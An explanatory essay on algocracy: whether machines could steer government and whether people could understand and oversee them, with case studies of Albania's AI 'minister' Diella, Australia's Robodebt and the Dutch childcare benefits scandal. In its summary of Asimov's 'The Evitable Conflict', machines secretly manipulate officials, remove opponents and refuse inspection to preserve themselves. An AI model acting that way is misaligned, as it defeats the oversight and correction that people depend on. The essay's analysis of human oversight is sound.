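# Government by machines: could AI systems come to steer politics, and could humans understand or oversee them?

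## What it would mean for machines to steer politics

Algocracy is government in which algorithms make public decisions or tightly constrain them. These algorithms range from fixed rules for calculating a pension to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that have learned from examples. Much of the recent debate concerns large language models, AI systems trained on text that answer, draft and reason in words. Albania has given an AI system, Diella, the title of minister. The broader question is whether machines could come to shape what a state does more than its elected leaders and officials do, and whether people could still understand and correct the result. The dispute is partly about whether machines might govern better or worse than people, and partly about legitimacy, a government's right to rule, which good results alone do not settle.

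### A governing machine

The idea is about as old as the computer. On 28 December 1948, the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* printed a review of *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener on control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer was Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a passion for logic. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any machine that could be called a computer existed at the time, and certainly none in France. Dubarle's review, which the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in full in *Règne machinal* (2021), drew on a short list of devices that were already running or looked feasible. These were machines to sort library references, predict an aircraft's position for anti-aircraft gunners, run a postal-cheque office and play chess. All of them collected data, worked through a set problem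 faster and more completely than a person could and, if necessary, carried out the solution.

Dubarle then went much further. Because economies and public opinion show statistical regularities, he thought one could imagine a machine that gathers figures on production and markets, allows for the average psychology of the population, and works out what will probably happen and which measure would serve best. He called it the *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, and thought it might make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians and their usual apparatus. The mathematics would come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The state would be the best-informed player in every part of the game and the sole coordinator of everyone's partial decisions. Anyone who played against it would have to cooperate with the plan or face ruin, without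 the state needing to use violence. Triclot explains that nobody could argue with such a machine because it alone would have both the data and the computing power to process them, so it would always be right.

Dubarle doubted that any of this was close. People react to the state of play, so the rules of the human game change while it is being played. He cited the Gallup poll's failure to predict Harry Truman's election that year as an example. He thought the system would be stable only if most players were ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, or had enough good will to leave their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that achieved statistical happiness through deliberate injustice. This part of the review has aged better than its list of machines, because in it Dubarle links successful prediction to the passivity of the people whose behaviour the machine predicts.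 He soon came to see the subject as less urgent. Triclot reports that he wrote in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954) but disagreed about where the danger lay. He thought the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He worried instead that a person or a bloc of people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had conceived them. He also counted bureaus, armies and corporations as machines, made up of people. He still saw danger in letting actual machines decide anything about people's conduct, and argued that people need to examine the principles of a machine's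 action first, because a machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally and one that can learn may make decisions they would not have made.

A decade later he took the machine itself more seriously. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". He argued that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to step in, its makers need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the purpose they actually want. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, where alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend.

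In "The Evitable Conflict", a story from *I, Robot* (1950), Isaac Asimov imagined supercomputers called the Machines running the world economy in 2052. As Deseret News (2026) recounts the plot, the Machines have eliminated famine and unemployment, but they are starting to glitch. A steel company produces too much, and a canal falls two months behind schedule. The World Co-ordinator asks for an inspection, but the head of research replies that no human could inspect the Machines, because engineers used one artificial brain to design a more complicated one and repeated the step ten times. When officials ask the Machine about the discrepancy, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

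The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes, by what she admits is guesswork, that nothing has gone wrong. She thinks the Machines have calculated that human welfare depends on their own survival, and that the small errors are causing their opponents to lose their posts. Disobedience is useless, since the Machines allow for each executive's expected disobedience in the next set of instructions. The Co-ordinator finds this horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. Her view is reasonable because Asimov has stipulated that no robot may harm a human being. Without that stipulation, the people in the story would be in the same position and could not tell that the safeguard was missing.

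### From advice to action

Delegation means handing a decision to a machine, and it comes in degrees. At the lowest level the machine advises, as when software forecasts next year's school enrolment and the council decides where to add classrooms. At the next level it drafts, as when a language model writes the reply to a resident's complaint and a clerk edits and signs it. At the third level the machine decides. For example, a roadside camera reads a number plate and the system issues a speeding fine, which no official reviews unless the driver objects. At the highest level the machine acts before anyone can intervene, as when security software on a ministry's network cuts a suspicious connection within milliseconds and the staff learn of it from the log.

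Formal authority over a machine's decisions can overstate how much control a person has. A clerk who signs three hundred machine-written letters a day may be entitled to refuse any of them but have time to read perhaps a few dozen. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. When U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, asked Wiener whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he replied that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". The clerk's problem, however, seems to be the number of letters. Meaningful human oversight requires a real ability to understand, check, refuse and reverse what the machine decides, and a signature is weak evidence of that ability.

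A machine can steer politics without having the power to decide. Suppose a finance minister has to close a budget gap and asks an AI system for options. Thousands of combinations of cuts and taxes would close it. The system returns three, each with a costing, and the minister chooses freely among them. But the system has excluded every other combination before any elected person has seen it. The costings matter as much as the selection of options. If the system underestimates what a fuel duty would cost rural households, the minister may choose it for what seem like excellent reasons.

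Human advisers have always had this kind of power over ministers, and ministers have coped by calling in a rival adviser. That remedy weakens if the ministries, the opposition and the newspapers all consult the same two or three systems. A system that supplies the list of options also partly determines the question. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior officials, observed in a 1980 article for *Le Monde* that a computer only answers questions, and that people always conceive and pose them. This was true of the computers he knew when he wrote the article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted beside Dubarle's. If enough offices hand over enough of the work of framing questions and options, people could lose their influence without any machine seizing power, a prospect now known as gradual disempowerment.

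Current systems are capable enough for governments to use them widely. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as helping governments allocate resources and increasingly informing the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems. They are less confident that it is reliable, listing weaknesses that include bias, misclassification, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and difficulty explaining why a system acted as it did.

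### Three sources of opacity

Legibility is how far a person can understand why a decision was made from the reasons or explanation given. Its absence, opacity, has three sources, each with a different remedy. The first is secrecy, where the agency or its supplier knows how the system works but will not disclose it. A court order or a disclosure law can compel them to. The second is lack of expertise. Even if the code is public, a shopkeeper who cannot read code needs someone independent who can to explain why her licence application failed.

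The remaining source is the system itself, because humans may be unable to follow how it works. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) explains that a machine learning program extracts patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Even an expert will typically not know what pattern the program found or how it found it, and the patterns change as new data and corrections come in. Publishing everything would give the expert an enormous table of numbers but no reason for the decision. Research on explainable AI tries to provide such reasons. Language models add a complication, since they will produce a fluent explanation when asked, whether or not it reflects how they reached the answer.

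In practice, the sources of opacity occur together. For instance, a supplier's claim of trade secrecy can hide that the supplier doesn't understand the system either, so a campaign that wins disclosure may still learn very little.

Müller cites an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that critics may be applying a double standard when they demand that machines explain their decisions, since humans often cannot explain their own. This is hard to deny for individual judgement, as a judge's written reasons may have little to do with what moved her. The argument has less force in politics, where explanation is also a means of control. Parliament can question a minister who gives bad reasons, colleagues can contradict him, and voters can remove him. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, raised a similar concern in 2018. Müller reports that he saw a fundamental problem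 for democracy in relying on a system that is supposedly superior to humans but cannot explain its decisions. The philosopher John Danaher has developed a related argument about legitimacy.

### Can people understand it, check it, reverse it?

These are separate questions to ask of any decision that a machine makes or shapes, though they are easily confused. A tax reform shows how they differ.

Imagine that a parliament asks an AI system for an income tax that raises as much as the present one but takes less from poorer households. The system writes a 300-page bill that replaces the tax bands with a formula of sixty variables, including age, rent, housing wealth and distance to work. A lawyer can follow every clause, and a taxpayer with a spreadsheet can work out what she owes. But nobody can explain why the formula is designed as it is, or why distance to work counts for more than rent,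 except that this combination scored best in the system's simulations.

Economists can check the formula without any insight into the system. They can run it on last year's tax returns and see who gains, who loses and whether the total comes out right. But they can't use those returns to see how people will respond once the formula is law, such as whether they will move house, retire early or take a job further away. Dubarle's difficulty applies here too, because people's responses change the conditions under which the formula was tested.

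Parliament keeps the legal power to repeal the act, and a majority can do so in an afternoon. But repeal is much more expensive and disruptive after three years, because by then employers have rebuilt their payrolls around the formula, families have chosen homes with it in mind, and the tax office has let go the people who knew how to run the old bands.

Anyone can understand a flat tax of 20 per cent, but if the only argument for it is a machine's forecast of growth, parliament may find the tax harder to check than the sixty-variable formula.

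### The case for machine rule

People who propose machine rule generally start, as Dubarle did, from the real failings of human officials. Officials are inconsistent. Two families with the same income and the same number of children can get different answers from different offices, whereas a fixed program would give both the same one. A language model may not, since its answers can vary with the wording of the question. Officials also take bribes and do favours for relatives, while software has no financial or family interests. Kalfon, who opposed government by computer, conceded that it made cheating and rigging harder. Policy also involves more detail than any minister can hold in mind or recalculate when prices move. A change to housing benefit, for example, affects rents, wages, tax receipts and a dozen other payments.

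Asimov gives Calvin a more radical defence. When the Co-ordinator protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never had one, because it had always been at the mercy of economic and social forces it did not understand. If she is right, machine rule would take away less than its critics suppose. She overstates the point, since voters who do not understand an economy can still dismiss the government that mismanages it, but the control people stand to lose is only partial.

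The practical advantages all have limits. A consistent program repeats its mistakes in every case it handles. People can still bribe whoever buys the system, picks its data or sets its targets, which was Wiener's worry, and Kalfon added that governing machines make their owners more effective but no wiser. A machine can only organise detail with respect to some goal, and Pournaras and colleagues note that there is no established science for choosing which goal a society should optimise for. They also report doubts about whether optimisation suits societies at all, because a single measure grossly simplifies them.

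The sensible version of the proposal, in which people set the goals and the machine chooses the means, doesn't fully solve this problem because goals and means don't separate cleanly. In the imaginary tax reform, parliament set the goal of raising the same revenue with less of it from the poor, but the formula still had to determine how much to charge a widow with a large house and hardly any income.

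## Albania's virtual minister, Diella

In September 2025, Albania's government gave an AI minister called Diella (Albanian for "sun") the job of cleaning up public procurement, the process by which a state buys roads, medicines and software from private firms. The reasoning was that software has no relatives to favour. Prime Minister Edi Rama, in office since 2013, calls Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he argued that technology has no friends and accepts no coffees.

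He was responding to widespread corruption. One in four Albanians who used public services admitted paying a bribe in the previous twelve months, according to the European Union's institute for security studies (EUISS, 2025). Albania also hopes to join the EU by 2030, and the EU expects it to reduce corruption first.

### From chatbot to minister

Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for official documents and other public services. According to the government account reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, it launched on 19 January 2025 and by that September had recorded 972,000 interactions and put its digital stamp on 36,000 documents. EUISS dates the portal's first "virtual public servant" to a year before that launch date. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian)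 built the system with Microsoft and runs it. Diella probably uses OpenAI's language models on Microsoft's cloud, although EUISS knew of no official document that confirmed this.

Diella's avatar has the face and voice of an Albanian actress, Anila Bisha. She says she agreed to their use for a virtual assistant and learned from a television news programme that they were now being used for a minister. In April 2026 she sued the government, which denies misusing her likeness.

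Rama presented the new minister on 11 September 2025. Over the next four days President Bajram Begaj issued two decrees, one appointing Rama as prime minister and the other appointing his cabinet. A clause in each also made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence, Diella. The clauses gave the software itself no power, which later decided a court case. The public, however, was told that Diella would oversee all public procurement contracts and that the tenders in which firms bid for them would be "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported.

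A week after the announcement, the government played parliament a three-minute speech by the avatar on two large screens. The script included the line that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) describes opposition members banging on their tables until the speaker closed the session after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. Other countries have had AI candidates and party leaders, but Diella's title came with a presidential decree.

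Rama later announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants intended for members of parliament. *Accession by Algorithm* (2026), an article on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, cited the announcement as the sort of headline that does little to reassure the public. If AKSHI also ran these assistants, an executive agency would be advising the legislators who are supposed to check the executive.

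### What the system does

Rama made two claims about Diella that are hard to reconcile. He promised tenders entirely free from corruption, but El País also quoted him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella and only wanted it to process data and give answers quickly. A system used this way is an adviser, and it can't guarantee clean tenders because the official who receives its advice can ignore it.

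Many outside observers believed the more ambitious claim. As late as January 2026, Verfassungsblog wrote that Diella's role included choosing who receives public tenders. No public evidence shows that Diella has made such a choice. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that it was still unclear whether anyone had trained Diella as an independent system.

In September 2026, a year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the director of Albania's procurement agency, told BIRN that the project was still in development and that those in charge had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. Specifications describe what a system should do, so the project may not yet have had software that could judge a bid. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (2026)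 published BIRN's findings in a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told EFE that Diella was essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

A different AI system may eventually handle tenders instead of Diella. Brojka (2026) understood from her enquiries that AKSHI would buy one, as she reports in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania, a Roadmap for Balanced Innovation*, a policy paper for the civil society group European Movement Albania. She called the prime minister's announcement borderline public relations. According to an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister aimed to introduce AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year.

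In 2024, before Diella became a minister, parliament amended the procurement law to allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions and monitor contracts. The amendments also allow AI to support a complaints system that automatically freezes and unfreezes tenders. This last use goes beyond advice, since freezing a tender stops a purchase and may cost a bidder money. Brojka found that the amendments do not specify how such systems will be monitored or which institution will be liable when they go wrong. AKSHI had not answered her questions by the time she published.

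### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, SPAK, accused AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, of working with a criminal group to control the agency's tenders. Both were put under house arrest. The investigation covers 19 purchases worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated tender values and directed millions of euros to companies connected to two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj. Police arrested Agasi in Durrës on 26 August 2026.

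Other allegations concern bribery and violence. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), reported that officials allegedly received cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged but not indicted the director, her deputy and two company owners, and no court had tested the accusations.

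None of this is evidence that Diella itself is corrupt. OCCRP reported that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and a month later EFE found no sign that anyone had used the platform in the alleged scheme. The investigation matters because the accused officials ran AKSHI, the agency that controls the platform. A bidder who distrusts the agency's leaders has little reason to trust the scores its computers produce.

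### Where the discretion goes

Suppose a ministry wants to buy software for its hospitals. Three officials score the bids, and one of them gives his cousin's firm more points than it deserves. The ministry then replaces the panel with a program that scores every bid in the same way, so the cousin gains nothing at that step. But someone still has to choose the scoring criteria. An official can require every bidder to have installed a similar product in five hospitals, knowing that only the cousin's firm has done so. The program will apply this rule consistently and exclude every other firm.

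If the program learns from past tenders, whoever supplies the records also influences the result. Brojka warns that a system trained on contracts won through hidden corruption will favour the firms that won them, and that using it will help make the outcome seem legitimate. She sensibly recommends removing problematic tenders from the data first, but this only removes corruption that somebody has already detected.

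An administrator with enough access to the servers could also read rival bids before the deadline, briefly change the weight given to price, or delete the log of that change. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. An audit would catch such tampering only if the auditor were independent of the agency running the system and had a copy of the log that the administrator could not alter. In January 2026, Verfassungsblog found that the prime minister's office and executive agencies such as AKSHI supervised the system, and that no parliamentary committee was responsible for it.

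Automation therefore moves discretion, the freedom to choose among permitted outcomes, from the officials who judge bids to the people who write the criteria, supply the data and run the servers. This second group is likely to be smaller, and one of its choices can affect every tender in the country. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member who chairs parliament's committee on European affairs, told El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuses. EUISS asks how anyone could trace the countless "micro-decisions" Diella would make in sorting and framing the information, even if an official signs the final award.

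The allegations against AKSHI also show how much corruption can happen outside the scoring of bids. An impartial program might have made it harder to choose winners in advance, if the accused officials had not written its criteria. It would not have prevented an inflated price ceiling, because the buyer sets the ceiling before any bids arrive. It also could not have helped a competitor whose kidnappers wanted him to drop his appeals.

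Moving discretion to fewer places can be an improvement if outsiders can inspect those places. An informal favour leaves no record, but anyone can test a published scoring rule on last year's tenders to see which firms it would have excluded. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thought that numerical criteria would leave less room for favouritism than words such as "sufficient". The electronic procurement system that Albania introduced in the mid-2000s won praise for spreading government contracts more widely and making them more transparent. Brazil's comptroller general uses an AI system called Alice to detect fraud in tenders, and academics and citizens in Spain have built an early-warning system for suspicious ones. Both tools let people outside a purchase check the officials making it. The Albanian amendments seem to have a different aim. Brojka inferred from their wording that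 they would make the administration's work easier without increasing public scrutiny.

### The Constitutional Court's decision

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or facilitated a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Thirty-nine members of parliament from the Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the two clauses about Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or statute. They also argued that the decrees broke the constitutional rules for appointing ministers.

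The court rejected the application by a majority on 8 October 2026, without ruling on the merits, and published its full reasoning on 9 November. Article 131 of the constitution lists the kinds of case the court can hear, and the judges considered three of them, according to the court's statement of 8 October, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

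The court can review whether general rules are compatible with the constitution, but the clauses concerned one named person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule. It can also settle disputes between state institutions over their powers. The judges accepted that the complaint might involve such a dispute, but held that these members of parliament could not bring it because they had not shown that the president had taken over one of their powers. The court can also decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found no office-holder whose eligibility it could examine.

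For this last finding, the judges had to decide what Diella is. They described it as an AI program that has no physical form or legal personality and cannot act independently, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it. It was also not a ministry, because it had no organisational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own, according to passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. The clauses alone were also not a sufficient legal basis for new powers, obligations or state structures, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026).

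The opposition therefore lost partly because Diella is not a minister, despite the government calling it one. Rama can keep using the title, but it carries no legal power. The court also described Diella as a tool for processing tender data faster and more efficiently, which was the purpose the government had announced. Only weeks earlier, the procurement agency's director had said the project was still in development.

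According to Radio Nacional (2026), the judges also set general limits on AI in public administration. Using a technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an institution or official. Public bodies need a clear and foreseeable legal framework for AI, especially where its results could affect people's rights. They must ensure human oversight, cybersecurity, data protection and safeguards against discrimination. European Union rules that do not yet bind Albania also require human oversight. Public bodies must also be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. Responsibility always remains with the body or official to whom the law gives the power.

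This answers the opposition's question in principle. The police should look for the official who had the power to award the contract, and that official cannot blame the software. In practice, the right person may be harder to find when one agency runs the tender, another runs the servers and a private company supplied the model. The court has not yet applied its conditions to a working system. One judge agreed with the result but objected to the length of the analysis. He thought the first ground was enough to reject the case, and that examining questions the applicants had not raised might make it harder for others to bring them later.

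Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They thought the court should have heard the case on its merits and struck out the clauses as incompatible with the constitution. They argued that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, calling Diella a minister was not just a political choice or a matter of image, because it conflicted with the laws on how the cabinet and the state administration are organised. The majority's reading protects the legal chain of responsibility, but the dissenters had a point about public accountability, since citizens who hear that a minister oversees tenders may reasonably expect someone in that office whom parliament can question and dismiss. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026) reported that Diella's appointment and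 operation remain in force after the ruling.

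## Automated debt and fraud decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

The Albanian court left responsibility for an automated decision with the official who has the legal power to make it. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands already had that responsibility when both countries automated parts of their benefit systems in the 2010s, but it did little to help the people who received wrongful demands for money. Neither government used anything like a modern language model. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a division that anyone could repeat on a calculator. It ran for more than four years, although government lawyers had warned beforehand that the method might be unlawful.

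### How income averaging created debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can receive the full payment even if they earned well earlier in the year, because the benefit is meant to help people when they need it. The tax office's records show only the total an employer paid over a period, and the employer could give that period as the whole financial year. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services spread this total evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

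Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports no income while on the benefit. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$13,000 that year. The software divides this by 26 and gets A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have A$6,500 of undeclared income from the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

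The software then turns this phantom income into a debt. Suppose, for simplicity, that a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. The software would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, and a 10 per cent penalty would bring the bill to A$2,860. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she worked, but this doesn't reduce the debt, because she claimed no benefit then.

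If her employer had given the exact dates, the software would have divided by 13 and found nothing wrong. But exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed every week. Students were also at risk, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry pointed out on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, that this mismatch can easily put a student's summer job and months of study into the same average.

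For years before Robodebt, the department had matched its data with the tax office's, but treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Robodebt dropped most of this work, according to an overview by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023 (reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The department now gave people a gross income figure and left them to disprove it. If they did not, the system raised a debt automatically. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as it had previously reviewed in a year.

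Disproving the figure could be very hard. The department asked for earnings from as long as five years earlier, though its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Former claimants often never saw a letter, because the department wrote to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer opened. If they didn't reply, the system averaged their income. It also averaged the annual total when people logged on and confirmed that it was correct, without warning them that it would. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation either.

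The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between about July 2015 and November 2019, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their benefits and tax refunds. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

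### Who knew about Robodebt

The department knew in 2014 that averaging was inaccurate. In its analysis that year, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from manually calculated ones, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at another department, Social Services, advised in the same year that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 a briefing to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, stated that the plan would need a change in the law.

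Officials then removed the word "averaging" from the proposal. The version that went to cabinet in March claimed that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The Commission found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled, because he knew of the earlier advice and did not ask why it had disappeared. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A new law would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively and pass through parliament in public.

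Frontline staff also noticed the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. By then newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had explained the fault in averaging to the responsible minister. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017.

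Australia had several institutions that might have forced it to do so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then, when the Ombudsman's staff pressed for it, sent it with a false explanation of how the scheme had since changed. In his report that April, the Ombudsman accepted that the system raised accurate debts on the available information. For the next two years, ministers defended the scheme by citing his report as proof that it was sound.

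The Administrative Appeals Tribunal did better, but only for people whose cases reached it. Its members set aside a number of debts because an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department accepted each decision without appealing and went on assessing other people's income in the same way. An appeal might have produced a ruling that applied more widely. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning that others had won.

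In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the invoice but never had the opinion finalised. The Commission inferred that the chief counsel of Human Services had not recommended independent advice in 2017 because she knew senior executives did not want to hear the likely answer. Officials had an incentive to stay silent, because everyone who passed the warning upwards would have had to explain why the department had ignored it before.

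Two women forced the government to address whether its method was lawful by going to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first applicant's debt, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on the method. Deanna Amato brought the second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt, and on 19 November the government announced it would stop relying on averaging alone. Morrison, who had since become prime minister, apologised in June 2020, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records.

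The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid a further A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of new documents, which supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. That claim ended in a second settlement rather than a trial. Justice Beach approved the settlement in June 2026, and it is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most of those who choose a fixed payment will get either A$1,000 or A$1,750, and people who claim larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments should end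 in March 2027 and the individually assessed ones should start in mid-2028, more than a decade after the scheme began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the amount later. During the 2010s it accused thousands of parents of fraud or serious negligence, often over missing paperwork, and demanded back everything they had received. It used a statistical model that was harder to understand than Robodebt's income averaging, although the model was only one part of the affair.

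From 2013 the authority used a risk-classification model to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. The model had learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it scored each application for its likelihood of error. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who received the file but no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An official who doesn't know whether the model flagged a family because of its income, its childcare hours or something irrelevant can't test the suspicion. The official can only search the file for something wrong, and automation bias may influence that search.

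One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of the second nationalities of 1.4 million Dutch citizens long after it should have deleted them, and had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. A foreign parent could therefore be checked when a Dutch parent with the same income and childcare bill would not be. Neither the foreign parent nor the official handling the file could see that nationality had contributed.

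The law determined what happened after a check. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves and prove that they had done so. For example, a mother might have had a bill of €10,000, of which the state covered €9,000, and receipts for only €800 of her own €1,000 share. A proportionate rule would have reduced her benefit slightly, but the tax authority would have reclaimed the full €9,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

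Families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes, and marriages broke up under the strain. The authorities placed more than a thousand children of affected parents outside the home, according to Statistics Netherlands. The agency later found that affected families had generally not faced child protection measures more often than similar families, so the count does not show how many placements the affair caused.

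Much of the harm came from human decisions and harsh law rather than from the model. In 2014 a special anti-fraud team suspected one childminding agency in Eindhoven and chose to stop the benefits of its customers as a group, before examining each family's case. Picking files by lottery would have spared foreign parents one source of unequal scrutiny, but anyone selected would still have faced the same ruinous repayment demand over a missing receipt. Under a proportionate law, a wrongly high score would usually have meant some worry and an afternoon looking for paperwork. The use of the model led to an unfair distribution of checks and concealed the reason for it. The harsh law also affected the model, because an application that officials had marked as incorrect over a small shortfall could become one of its training examples.

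The division of blame is different in Australia, where the calculation itself produced false debts, but automation is still only part of the explanation. The department began in July 2015 with a manual version that used the same averaging rule. The online system then multiplied the errors and removed the officer who might have phoned an employer. After the public outcry in early 2017, the minister had staff carry out a manual step before any averaging. Over the following three financial years, between 52 and 66 per cent of debt calculations still used averaging. Returning staff to the process changed little while they had to apply the same rule.

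### Why the Dutch correction also took years

Parents noticed first, and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, pursued the Eindhoven cases for years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents in those cases. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in a report on more than 200 of the families. He also recommended compensation, but the authority did not follow his advice at the time.

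Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept the story in public view, as did two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, who had trouble getting complete answers from the government. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Until October 2019, the Council of State read the law as all-or-nothing and considered the full demand legally required, so it upheld the unjust demands when parents appealed.

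In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and Rutte went on to lead the next government. A broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), warned that the underlying patterns remained and could produce another scandal.

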